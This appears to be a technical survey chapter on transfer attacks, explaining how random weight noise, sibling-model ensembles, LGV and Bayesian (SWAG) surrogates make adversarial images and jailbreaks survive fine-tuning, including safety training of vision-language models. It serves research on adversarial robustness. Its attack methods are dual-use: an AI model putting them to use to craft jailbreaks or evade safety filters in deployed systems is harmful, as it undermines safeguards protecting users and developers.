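Each entry of the noise $\epsilon$ that random weight perturbation adds to $\theta_0$ is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. With $d$ weights, the average squared length of the noise is $d\sigma^2$, so its length is about

$$\lVert\epsilon\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt d.$$

Random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ weights has length about $\sigma\sqrt d$, which is $0.001\times 10{,}000=10$ for 100 million weights and $\sigma=0.001$. The length barely varies between draws because the random differences between so many entries cancel out. An attacker who can estimate the distance $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ that fine-tuning moves the weights, perhaps by fine-tuning a copy, can match it by setting $\sigma=\lVert\Delta\rVert/\sqrt d$.

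Matching the direction is practically impossible. Take any fixed displacement $\Delta$ and measure how far the noise moves along it. That distance is itself a Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, or 0.001 here. Dividing by the noise's length of 10 gives a typical cosine of

$$\lvert\cos(\epsilon,\Delta)\rvert\sim\frac{\sigma}{\sigma\sqrt d}=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}=0.0001,$$

which is within about 0.006 degrees of a right angle. A cosine of even 0.001 would need a draw ten standard deviations from the mean, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{22}$. Changing $\sigma$ makes no difference, since it cancels out of the formula.

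Noise therefore doesn't bring the surrogate closer to the target. If the real displacement also has length 10, the base model is 10 from the fine-tuned variant, and the noisy copy is about $\sqrt{10^2+10^2}\approx 14.1$ from it. If noise helps an attack, it must do so by making the attack robust to weight changes in general, which depends on how the attack loss responds to such changes.

Even when noise has the same length as a reinforcement-learning displacement, it spreads the change differently across the weights. A displacement of length 10 that changes 15% of the weights must move each of them by about 0.0026, while noise of the same length moves every weight by about 0.001.

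The wrong direction in the weights also shows up in the model's activations. Gröger and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes a model's internal state at the last token of an input. On 17 tasks, LoRA changed this state in nearly the same direction for different inputs, with an average cosine of 0.91 between each input's change and the average change. Full fine-tuning gave 0.90. Most of this uniformity probably comes from the base model, since a LoRA with random weights reached 0.84. The direction, however, came from training. The average change from trained LoRA had a cosine of 0.64 with vectors that Gröger and colleagues had trained separately for the same task, compared with 0.06 for a random LoRA. If Gaussian noise acts like a random LoRA, it also changes the internal state in a similar direction for all inputs, but not in the direction that training would.

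A more realistic simulation would learn the distribution of displacements from real fine-tuned models. In *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024) collected over 60,000 copies of one image generator, each fine-tuned to depict a different person. They described the copies' weights using a subspace (a limited set of directions) and could sample from it to create new customized models. For that kind of fine-tuning, these samples should be far better substitutes for an unseen variant than isotropic noise. But all these copies were fine-tuned for the same purpose, and an attacker is unlikely to have thousands of variants that resemble a company's private assistant.

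### Does random noise find fine-tuned skills?

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, offer a reason to take Gaussian noise more seriously. They added noise with $\sigma=0.005$ to Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights and counted how often a noisy copy did better on a task than the original. If $s$ is the score on the task and $m$ the required improvement, they define the solution density as

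$$\delta(m)=\Pr_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[s(\theta_0+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta_0)+m\big].$$

The density of improved copies rose with model size. These copies were mostly specialists, so one that got better at arithmetic might get worse at chemistry. Gan and Isola conclude that a dense "thicket" of task experts surrounds the weights of a large pretrained model.

RandOpt, a training method based on this finding, makes up to 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on a small set of examples, keeps the best 50 and has them vote on the answer to each new question. It mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement-learning methods with the same training compute, although those methods usually gave only one answer per question while RandOpt had 50 votes. Some of the gain was also superficial. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained 12.3 points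 from problems it had previously got wrong and 19.0 points from putting correct answers in the required format.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains and then obtained most of them without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The researchers drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added the same numbers to the logits at every step, for every question. Each set of random numbers replaced one noisy copy, and the selection and voting stayed the same.

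On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, this raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct from 63.3% to 81.3%. Weight noise reached 74.7% with the same number of copies and 80.7% with five times as many, nearly matching the frozen model. With 5,000 copies each, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each was significantly better on three. Adding noise to just one layer recovered much of the gain on Countdown, a number puzzle. Dufour and colleagues attribute the gains to varied answers, selection and voting. On strong models, sampling ordinary answers with some randomness and taking a majority vote worked about as well as weight noise.

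They add that useful structure may still exist around the pretrained weights. Gröger and colleagues think it does, and that adding random noise to the weights sometimes produces an "expert", a model that performs a task well. They measured how far they could rotate and rescale a trained vector before it lost its effect, and noise produced experts more often for behaviors that tolerated larger changes. Even in the quarter of cases that tolerated the largest changes, though, noise produced an expert in only 17%, and it produced none in the quarter that tolerated the smallest. On GSM8K, they kept the best 20 of 300 noisy copies, and on average only a fifth of those still beat the original model on new questions. They drew far fewer copies than Gan and Isola, so a larger search might have found more experts.

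If Gan and Isola are right, a noisy copy could be far from a fine-tuned variant in weight space and still have a similar skill. Noise would then be a somewhat better substitute for fine-tuning than one would expect from the cosine. It would still be an imperfect one, because RandOpt keeps only the best copies, while an attacker who adds fresh noise at every step uses every draw. Two models that solve the same problems may also respond differently to an adversarial input.

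The result from Dufour and colleagues removes much of the reason to think that noisy copies resemble fine-tuned models at all. It doesn't make weight noise useless to an attacker, however, because a random bias on the outputs can't replace it when someone is crafting an adversarial example. Write the model's logits as $z(x;\theta)$. For a fixed bias $b$,

$$\nabla_x\big[z(x;\theta_0)+b\big]=\nabla_x z(x;\theta_0),$$

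so the bias leaves unchanged how each logit responds to a change in the input. It can only alter how much each logit counts in the attack loss. Weight noise alters the response itself, as real fine-tuning generally does. The two kinds of noise can therefore produce the same accuracy after a vote and still steer an attack toward different perturbations.

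## How does random weight perturbation help an attack survive fine-tuning?

An attacker who can't see the fine-tuned weights can look for an adversarial example that works on many slightly different versions of the base model. Random weight perturbation draws these versions from a Gaussian centered on the base weights, $P=\mathcal N(\theta_0,\sigma^2I)$, with the same spread in every direction. *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses equal spread because the distribution of target models' weights is unknown and nearly impossible to estimate. Its targets are separately trained networks, mostly with different architectures. An attacker who has the target's own base model knows more about the target's likely weights, since fine-tuned weights follow some regular patterns, but a Gaussian needs no data or extra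 training.

### The algorithm

The method changes only one thing in projected gradient descent, the weights at which the attacker computes the gradient. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw a noise vector $e_t$ from $\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$, with one random number for each weight.
2. Add it to the base weights and compute the input gradient there, $\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta_t;\theta_0+e_t)$.
3. Update the perturbation and project it back into the budget:

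$$\delta_{t+1}=\Pi_S\big(\delta_t-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta_t;\theta_0+e_t)\big).$$

4. Discard $e_t$, return to $\theta_0$ and repeat with fresh noise.

Returning to $\theta_0$ before each draw keeps the weights from drifting away from the base model. If the attacker added each new draw to the old noise instead, the noise would have a standard deviation of $10\sigma$ after 100 steps.

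Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, use one draw per step for 50 steps. No single step follows the average over the noise, but the perturbation builds up over all 50, much as ordinary training makes progress with one small batch of data at a time. The alternative is to average the gradient over $M$ draws before each step:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta_t;\theta_0+e_{t,i}).$$

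Averaging the gradient over $M$ draws shrinks its random part by a factor of $\sqrt M$ and multiplies the computation by $M$, so four draws halve the randomness but take four times the computation. Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer better when they use more sampled models, but that test used a fixed set of models drawn before the attack began. It is still unclear whether an attacker limited to 50 gradient computations should take 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five.

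With one draw per step, the attack needs as many gradient computations as an ordinary one. Many image classifiers need extra computation because they use batch normalization, which rescales a layer's activations using averages stored during training. Those averages no longer fit once the weights change, so Gubri and colleagues refresh them after every change by running 10% of the training data through the network. For ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images, that means about 128,000 images per draw. To save time while choosing $\sigma$, they made only 10 noisy copies and cycled through them. Most transformers don't have this problem because their normalization computes averages from the current input.

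### What averaging over noise does to the loss

Take one altered input $x+\delta$ and hold it fixed, so that the attack loss depends only on the weights. For small noise, a Taylor expansion around the base weights gives

$$\ell(\theta_0+e)\approx\ell(\theta_0)+g^\top e+\tfrac12\,e^\top He.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the weights, so $g^\top e$ is how much the loss would change if the gradient stayed constant. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

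Averaging over the noise removes the first-order term, because every entry of $e$ has mean zero and is as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. In the second-order term, the average of $e_ie_j$ is zero for two different weights and $\sigma^2$ for the same weight, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb E\big[\tfrac12\,e^\top He\big]=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}H_{ij}\,\mathbb E[e_ie_j]=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_iH_{ii}=\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

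The average attack loss is therefore about

$$\ell(\theta_0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

The trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature over all the weights. It is large when moving the weights slightly in either direction tends to raise the attack loss. Noise penalizes inputs that work only at the exact weights of the base model, because their trace is large.

Suppose candidate A has an attack loss of 0.1 on the base model and a trace of 400, while candidate B has a loss of 0.3 and a trace of 20. At $\sigma=0.05$, the factor $\sigma^2/2$ is 0.00125. The average loss is $0.1+0.5=0.6$ for A and $0.3+0.025=0.325$ for B, so an attack with noise selects B even though A has the lower loss on the base model.

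Zhang, Li and Ju (2023), in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, derived the same formula for a network's training loss. On several fine-tuned networks, its predictions were within 3% of the average loss measured over 100 noise draws. This is encouraging for attackers, but the formula may be less accurate for the attack loss on a single altered input, which is a different function of the weights. The trace of its Hessian could even be negative, in which case noise would lower the average loss.

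Without curvature, noise would do nothing on average. Suppose the attacker wants to raise a score that is linear in the weights, $s=\theta^\top\phi(x)$, where the features $\phi(x)$ don't depend on $\theta$. With $J_\phi$ for the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the input, the gradient on a noisy copy is

$$\nabla_x s=J_\phi^\top(\theta_0+e)=J_\phi^\top\theta_0+J_\phi^\top e.$$

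The last term averages to zero, which leaves the gradient of the base model.

A loss computed from such a score usually has some curvature even though the score has none. For the logistic loss $\log(1+\exp(-s))$, the trace is $p(1-p)\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^2$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives the output the attacker wants. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. For features of the same size, the penalty is about 25 times smaller for an input well past the decision boundary than for one on it. Noise therefore favors inputs that succeed by a wide margin. A wide margin is also one likely reason that one of the two attacks on deepfake detectors transferred so much better than the other.

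The loss from a single draw can be far from the average because the first-order term $g^\top e$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\lVert g\rVert$. If $\lVert g\rVert$ is 20 for candidate A, one draw at $\sigma=0.05$ typically moves its loss up or down by 1, which is twice the 0.5 that the curvature adds. Averaging 50 draws reduces the standard deviation of this term to about 0.14.

Zhang, Li and Ju ran into a similar problem in training. Adding noise to the weights at each step improved the test accuracy of fine-tuned image classifiers by only about half a percentage point, and they suspected that the randomness was hiding the effect of the curvature. Their remedy was to use each draw twice, once added and once subtracted:

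$$\tfrac12\big[\ell(\theta_0+e)+\ell(\theta_0-e)\big]\approx\ell(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\,e^\top He.$$

The first-order term now cancels within each pair. A pair requires two gradient computations. Compared with two independent draws, which require the same number, a pair gave 3.6% better test accuracy on average. Two pairs added another 1.2%. The same algebra holds when an attacker optimizes an input, but the experiments only optimized weights, so an attack might gain more or less than this.

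### How much noise, and where

The penalty grows with the square of $\sigma$, so doubling $\sigma$ quadruples the penalty. Too little noise doesn't change the outcome; in the example above, A still has the lower average loss when $\sigma$ is below about 0.032. With too much noise, the surrogate stops working as a classifier, and its gradients carry little information about the target.

The useful range can be narrow. Gubri and colleagues settled on $\sigma=0.005$ for ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25.6 million weights, and report that only a small range of values helped. Some of their other measurements suggest why. The trace for the network's ordinary loss on training images was about 16,258, so the formula gives an increase in that loss of about 0.2 at $\sigma=0.005$ and 0.8 at $\sigma=0.01$. When they moved the weights a distance of 100 in random directions, which corresponds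 to a $\sigma$ of about 0.02, the loss rose by 6.67. A classifier that gave all 1,000 ImageNet classes the same probability would have a loss of about 6.9, so with four times the useful noise the surrogate was doing no better than guessing. (The formula gives an increase of only 3.2 at that distance, so the second-order approximation had also broken down.)

Li and colleagues got the best transfer at $\sigma=0.012$ with a smaller network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. Their noisy copies remained accurate: at $\sigma=0.009$, the worst of 100 copies had an accuracy of 90.59%, compared with 91.68% without noise. An attacker can find a rough upper limit for $\sigma$ by checking accuracy on the surrogate alone, but finding the best value requires measuring transfer to other networks. Gubri and colleagues chose theirs by measuring transfer to the target networks on a separate set of images. An attacker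 who gets no feedback from the target would have to use substitutes, such as copies of the base model that the attacker has fine-tuned.

One value of $\sigma$ may also suit some layers and not others. Noise of 0.005 is half the size of a typical weight in a layer whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, but only a twentieth in a layer where the standard deviation is 0.1. In the Simulated Ensemble Attack, Wang and colleagues therefore scale the noise to each layer,

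$$e_l\sim\mathcal N\big(0,(\sigma s_l)^2I\big),$$

where $s_l$ is the standard deviation of the base weights in layer $l$ and $\sigma=0.3$. The first of these two layers would get noise of 0.003 and the second noise of 0.03. Scaling also removes an arbitrary feature of unscaled noise. In many networks, one can multiply the weights of one layer by 10 and divide those of the next by 10 without changing any output. Unscaled noise would affect these two equivalent networks differently, while scaled noise affects them in the same way.

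At $\sigma=0.3$, the noise added to a layer has about 30% of the norm of the layer's weights, assuming the weights average roughly zero. Ordinary fine-tuning probably moves the weights much less. The noise seems closer to a stress test than to the simulation of fine-tuning trajectories that Wang and colleagues describe, because its direction and size both differ from those of the weight changes in a typical fine-tuning run.

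The choice of layers matters because each layer contributes its own part of the penalty. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees* (2022) gives a version of the expansion with separate noise for each layer. If layer $l$ has noise of standard deviation $\sigma_l$ and $H_{ll}$ is the block of the Hessian for that layer's weights, the average attack loss is about

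$$\ell(\theta_0)+\tfrac12\sum_l\sigma_l^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H_{ll}).$$

A layer without noise adds nothing to the sum, so the attack isn't optimized to reduce the input's sensitivity to changes in that layer. Adding noise to a layer that fine-tuning won't change restricts the attack for no direct benefit. For instance, if a company replaces the output layer, there is little point in making the attack robust to small changes in the old one.

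Wang and colleagues add noise only to the vision encoder of Qwen2-VL, to avoid disrupting the text that the language model generates. All four of their fine-tuning schemes change the language model, and one changes nothing else, but noise in the encoder may still help indirectly. It varies the encoding that the language model receives, so the image has to work across a range of encodings. A fine-tuned language model may respond as the attacker wants to much of that range.

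The noise also made their gradients so variable that the optimization had difficulty reaching replies the model was unlikely to give, so they added a text instruction that steers the model toward the intended reply. The success of their full attack therefore can't be attributed to noise alone.

### When fine-tuning works against the attack

A real displacement $\Delta$ is a single vector, so there is no averaging to remove the first-order term:

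$$\ell(\theta_0+\Delta)\approx\ell(\theta_0)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

This term can be much larger for fine-tuning than for noise, which is almost at right angles to $g$. If a displacement has the same length as the noise and its cosine with $g$ is $c$, its first-order effect on the loss is $c\sqrt d$ times that of a typical noise draw, where $d$ is the number of weights. With 100 million weights, a cosine of only 0.01 makes the effect 100 times as large. A slight tendency of fine-tuning to move the weights against the attack can therefore change the loss by more than the noise that the input was optimized to withstand.

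Safety training has this tendency by design. Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users*, state the relation for training that teaches a language model to ignore malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. If $L$ is the loss that the company minimizes and $\eta$ the learning rate, one training step changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla_\theta L$, and the attack loss becomes

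$$\ell(\theta_0-\eta\nabla_\theta L)\approx\ell(\theta_0)-\eta\,g^\top\nabla_\theta L.$$

(Yang and colleagues write this for the log-probability of the attacker's output, which is the negative of the attack loss here.) Such training makes the attacker's output less likely, so weight changes that lower $L$ should tend to raise $\ell$. In that case $g^\top\nabla_\theta L$ is negative, and the increases in $\ell$ accumulate over many steps as long as the two gradients keep pointing in roughly opposite directions. Yang and colleagues call their argument a heuristic, and it is least reliable for long training runs, where the weights may move too far for a first-order approximation.

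But when a company trains a model on school mathematics, there is no particular reason to expect the gradient of $L$ to line up with $g$ in either direction. The first-order term should then be small, leaving mostly the curvature term, which noise helps with. An attack should therefore survive benign fine-tuning more easily than safety training.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose candidate B's loss of 0.3 is the negative log-probability of the reply the attacker wants. The base model then gives that reply with a probability of about 74%. Suppose also that benign training and safety training each add 0.1 to the loss through curvature. If the first-order term adds another 0.05 in benign training, the loss rises to 0.45 and the probability falls to 64%. If it adds 2 in safety training, the loss rises to 2.4 and the probability falls to 9%.

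Noise may still give some protection against safety training, because an input that succeeds by a wide margin also tends to have a smaller $g$. With the logistic loss and a linear score, $g$ has length $(1-p)\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, which is ten times smaller at $p=99\%$ than at $p=90\%$. But the noise isn't concentrated in the directions in which safety training moves the weights, so an input with a small trace can still have a steep slope in one of them.

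Wang and colleagues' experiments support the prediction in one comparison and contradict it in another. They fine-tuned every part of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, once on 205,000 general-purpose examples and once on 3,927 safety examples. Attack images made with weight noise but without the added text instruction produced the intended reply in 52.50% of cases after the general-purpose fine-tuning and 17.69% after the safety fine-tuning. Because the general-purpose dataset was about 50 times as large, the difference probably isn't because safety training moved the weights further.

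When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned only the language model, the order reversed for attack images made without noise, which survived safety training better than general-purpose training. With a budget of 16/255, these images produced the intended reply in 41.15% of cases after safety training and 3.53% after general-purpose training. The order was the same at the larger budgets.

This may be because a reply has to contain an exact phrase to count as a success. The general-purpose dataset consists of long, informative answers, and training on it may have taught the model to begin its replies differently without making it any safer. Whether fine-tuning works against an attack depends on the exact output the attacker is optimizing for, and even benign training can make that output less likely.

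### Why noise on the gradient is not a substitute

Gubri and colleagues found that adding noise to the surrogate's weights improved transfer to all eight of their target networks. Weight noise makes the attacker's gradient random, so they tested whether any randomness would keep an attack from fitting too closely to the surrogate. They left the weights alone and added Gaussian noise directly to the input gradient at every step. This didn't improve transfer at any standard deviation they tried, from 0.0000001 to 0.01.

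They explain the difference with another expansion. To first order, the input gradient on a noisy copy is

$$\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0+e)\approx\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0)+Je,$$

where the matrix $J$ has a row for each pixel and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel's gradient changes with that weight. Weight noise therefore acts like Gaussian noise on the gradient with covariance $\sigma^2JJ^\top$. Noise added directly to the gradient has a covariance proportional to the identity matrix, so it disturbs every pixel by the same amount and independently of the others.

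In a model with three pixels, two weights and the score $\theta_1(x_1+x_2)+10\,\theta_2x_3$, the input gradient is $(\theta_1,\theta_1,10\,\theta_2)$. Adding noise $(e_1,e_2)$ to the weights changes this gradient by $(e_1,e_1,10\,e_2)$. The gradients of the first two pixels always change by the same amount because the pixels share a weight, and the third pixel's gradient is ten times as noisy. Noise added directly to the gradient would not reproduce either effect.

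This structure could help because the attack uses only the gradient's sign. If a pixel's gradient depends heavily on the exact weights, its sign flips between draws and the pixel's steps largely cancel. A pixel with a stable gradient moves steadily toward the perturbation limit. Gubri and colleagues conclude that the structure of the noise is the key to better transfer.

Their comparison doesn't quite establish this, since the two kinds of noise also differ in the average loss that the attack lowers. *The Ultimate Combo* (2023) studies adding noise to the input instead, and proves that averaging over this noise makes the surrogate's gradient change more slowly as the input changes. This should keep the gradient more consistent from one attack step to the next. The same second-order expansion applies, but with the Hessian taken with respect to the input. In the table, $u$ is Gaussian noise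 with the dimensions of the input, and the subscripts on $H$ show which Hessian is meant.

| Where the noise goes | Gradient at each step | Average loss that the attack lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | $\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0+e)$ | $\ell+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H_\theta)$ |
| Input | $\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta+u;\theta_0)$ | $\ell+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\mathrm{tr}(H_x)$ |
| Gradient | $\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta;\theta_0)+u$ | $\ell$ |

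Noise on the gradient may fail because it lacks the right structure, or because it adds no penalty for curvature. Drawing weight perturbations in pairs, $e$ and $-e$, could separate the two explanations. If $G(e)$ is the input gradient at weights $\theta_0+e$, then $\tfrac12[G(e)+G(-e)]$ keeps the curvature penalty and removes the structured noise. The combination $G(0)+\tfrac12[G(e)-G(-e)]$ keeps the structured noise and removes the curvature penalty, at least up to second order in the noise. If only the first improved transfer, the curvature penalty would be responsible. If only the second did, the structured noise would be responsible, as Gubri and colleagues propose.

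## Are ensembles or averages of trained weights better than random noise?

In most comparisons, an attack is much stronger when it uses weights from real training instead of copies of the surrogate with random noise added. Random noise spreads the weights equally in every direction, whereas training moves them in patterns. Using trained weights takes more time or computing power. The largest gains come from tests on separately trained networks, and there is less evidence on fine-tuned variants, with more mixed results.

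### Attacking several related models at once

Suppose the attacker can find or train $K$ siblings of the target, models that started from the same weights. The attack can then minimize their average attack loss:

$$\min_{\delta\in S}\ \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(x+\delta;\theta_k).$$

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer and colleagues tested how much ensembles help an image jailbreak transfer to other models. They optimized one image to make a model answer many different harmful requests, and had Claude 3 Opus score how harmful and useful the answers were. An image optimized on a single model had little or no effect on any other, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. Optimizing on an ensemble of eight assorted models did not improve transfer. In all three ensembles they tried, the image worked on all eight models but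 on none outside the ensemble.

Optimizing against eight models took about as many steps as optimizing against one. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that images give the optimization too much freedom. There are about $10^{1{,}900{,}000}$ possible 512 × 512 color images, compared with roughly $10^{100}$ possible strings of 20 tokens. An image could therefore work on eight unrelated models at once without exploiting anything they have in common. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why adding unrelated models to the ensemble didn't help.

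The image scored about 87.5% on the attacked model, which had trained for one pass (an epoch) over an instruction dataset. It raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60% on closely related models that began from the same weights but trained on one or two extra datasets. After the attacked model trained for two more epochs on the same data, the image scored about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

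That last test is the closest to fine-tuning because the target is the attacked model after further training. The image lost most of its effect even though the data had not changed. But the two extra epochs tripled the total training, and the image worked better on checkpoints from only a quarter or half an epoch later.

One related model resisted the attack completely. Developers had trained the attacked model's projector, the part that passes the encoded image to the language model, together with the language model. For the resistant model, they trained the projector alone first and then trained both together. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this amounts to starting the joint training with a different projector.

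In the final experiment, they used each of the nine related models in turn as the target and attacked one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they attacked more models, and with eight it came close to the maximum for every target except the one trained in two stages, on which even eight had no effect.

The improvement from two models to eight seems to come from more variety. It probably isn't due to closer surrogates, since the pairs were already the two models judged closest to the target. But the near-perfect scores are misleadingly high, because most of the targets fall between models in the ensemble. When the target is the checkpoint at 1.5 epochs, for example, the ensemble includes the checkpoints at 1.25 and 2 epochs from the same training run, which nobody attacking a company's private model would have.

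The result on the two-stage model is more useful for judging ensembles. None of the eight surrogates was trained in two stages, so the ensemble did not include the feature that set this target apart. Adding siblings seems to help an attack survive the kinds of change those siblings contain, but a company may have changed its model in a different way.

Later work suggests that adversarial images transfer between vision-language models more often than earlier results implied, but it does not overturn the result on jailbreaks. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three public image-and-text encoders to alter pictures by at most 16/255 so that a model would describe a different, chosen scene. This worked 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models. On six of those models, the average success rate was 60.0% to 74.9% with one or two encoders, 81.4%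 with three and 82.2% with four, so adding a fourth encoder helped little.

An attack counted as successful if the model's captions for the altered picture and the chosen picture were sufficiently similar. This is easier than a jailbreak, which has to change how the model responds as well as how it interprets the image. The attack can still do harm. When Nie and colleagues asked two commercial models to flag unsafe images, it cut the detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% for one model and from 65.7% to 1.0% for the other.

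The Simulated Ensemble Attack is more relevant to jailbreaking fine-tuned variants. It makes its images using noisy copies of one base model instead of sibling models, and those images survived some kinds of fine-tuning. Real siblings are therefore not always necessary, but none of these studies compares the two approaches on the same targets.

### Collecting weights by further training

An attacker without siblings can make a set of trained weights from the surrogate alone. Gubri and colleagues call their method for this LGV, short for Large Geometric Vicinity. It works as follows:

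1. Take a trained classifier and continue training it on its original data with a high learning rate that never falls. For ResNet-50, they used 0.05, half the rate at which its original training began.
2. Save the weights four times per epoch. Ten epochs give 40 sets.
3. Shuffle the sets and attack them in turn, computing the gradient on one set at each step and starting again after the fortieth.

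Training normally ends with a low learning rate so that the weights settle. A high constant rate keeps them moving and lets them leave the region where they had settled. Each update is still partly random because it uses a random batch of data, but this randomness moves the weights much further in some directions than in others.

The movement lowered test accuracy from 76.14% for the original model to 70.83% for the 40 saved models together, but the saved models were far better surrogates. The table gives attack success rates in percent, counting any wrong label as a success. Each attack used 50 gradient computations and could change pixels by up to 4/255. All eight targets had correctly classified the 2,000 original images.

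| Surrogate | Average over eight targets | ResNet-50 trained separately | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.1 | 45.3 | 5.3 |
| Original model with Gaussian noise | 31.4 | 60.6 | 6.6 |
| Average of the 40 saved models | 50.3 | 84.9 | 12.2 |
| That average with Gaussian noise | 55.8 | 90.2 | 13.5 |
| The 40 saved models in turn | 70.9 | 95.4 | 25.3 |

Gaussian noise raised the original model's average success rate by about 8 points, and LGV raised it by about 48. Combining LGV with random image resizing and momentum, which smooths the attack's steps, raised the average further, to 81.6%, which suggests that varying the input has a benefit beyond that of varying the weights.

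Gubri and colleagues tested whether the directions in which the saved models differ are special. The forty saved models span at most 39 of the 25.6 million dimensions around their average. Adding noise in all dimensions to the same average produced models whose adversarial examples transferred much less well than those from the saved models, so the directions do seem to matter.

They then ranked the directions by how much the saved models varied along them and rebuilt the attack with only the top few, adding more each time. Against the separately trained ResNet-50, success rose almost in proportion to the share of the variation included. Against Inception v3, which has a different design, each direction added about the same amount regardless of how much the models varied along it. The directions in which training moves the weights furthest seem to help most against targets that resemble the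 surrogate. A fine-tuned model resembles its base model more than any of these targets resembled the surrogate, so the pattern might be stronger for fine-tuned models, but the experiment didn't include one.

Gubri and colleagues ran LGV on a second ResNet-50, trained from a different random start, and added its deviations to the average of the first. The success rate was on average 8.6 points higher than with Gaussian noise, but 7.5 points lower than with the first network's own deviations. The second network's deviations also beat noise by 10.0 points when halved and added to an ordinary trained network. At full size, the success rate was 32.8 points lower.

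Separately trained networks usually order their neurons differently, so a direction in one network's weight space should have little relevance to another's. Gubri and colleagues take the result as evidence that different solutions share geometric properties. A more modest explanation is that the weight changes carry over because they are largest in the layers and types of weight that can change a lot without ruining either network. Gubri and colleagues used Gaussian noise of the same size in every layer. If the modest explanation is right, noise with a suitable size for each layer would recover part of LGV's advantage without any training.

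### Learning the shape of the noise

A learned Gaussian lies between random noise and a fixed set of saved models. Li and colleagues estimate it with SWAG, a method that other researchers developed to measure a network's uncertainty. As training continues, SWAG keeps track of each weight's mean and variance over the intermediate models:

$$\bar\theta_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{k,i},\qquad v_i=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\theta_{k,i}^2-\bar\theta_i^{\,2}.$$

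The attack then draws fresh weights from a Gaussian with this mean and these variances, multiplied by a constant $c$, plus a little isotropic noise:

$$\theta\sim\mathcal N\big(\bar\theta,\ c\,\mathrm{diag}(v)+\sigma^2I\big).$$

If one weight takes the values 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 during training and another takes 0.119, 0.120 and 0.121, both have a mean of 0.12, but the learned noise moves the first about 20 times as far as the second. Li and colleagues call the attack Bayesian because the Gaussian approximates a posterior distribution, which describes the weights that remain plausible after training.

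A full covariance matrix would also record which weights move together, but for ResNet-50 it would have more than 600 trillion entries. SWAG can store an approximation built from a few directions. Li and colleagues found that adding this approximation made little difference to the success rate, so they used only the variances. This somewhat supports the modest explanation of the borrowed deviations, because it suggests that how far each weight moves matters more than which weights move together.

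They also change the training. At each step they find a small shift of the weights that raises the training loss as much as possible, and train the network to have a low loss with the shifted weights too. The copies they draw afterwards are more accurate. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of the worst of 100 copies rose from 90.59% to 91.91%.

Testing whether the learned shape helps requires separating its effect from that of this extra training. The figures below are for attacks from ResNet-18 on six other architectures, with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

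| Surrogate on CIFAR-10 | Average success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Single trained model | 43.06 |
| Isotropic Gaussian, no further training | 57.36 |
| Isotropic Gaussian, with further training | 78.98 |
| Learned Gaussian, with further training | 83.38 |

The further training added about 22 points, and the learned Gaussian added only about 4 more. Those 4 points may not all come from the shape of the noise, because SWAG also moves the center of the Gaussian to the average of the intermediate models, and Li and colleagues used a higher learning rate with it.

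The method's best-known result is a gain of about 19 points on ImageNet over LGV, the strongest competing method in the comparison. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a limit of 8/255, it reached an average success rate of 91.33% on ten other architectures, compared with 72.28% for LGV and 27.69% for an ordinary attack. Because the gain is over LGV, it does not measure how much a learned Gaussian improves on an isotropic one.

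Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, later compared the methods again on a harder set of targets that included vision transformers. They ran LGV with five saved models per step, which works better than its default of one. LGV reached 45.20% and the original Bayesian attack 56.06%, so the Bayesian attack's lead shrank to about 11 points. The extra models, the new targets or both may explain the smaller lead.

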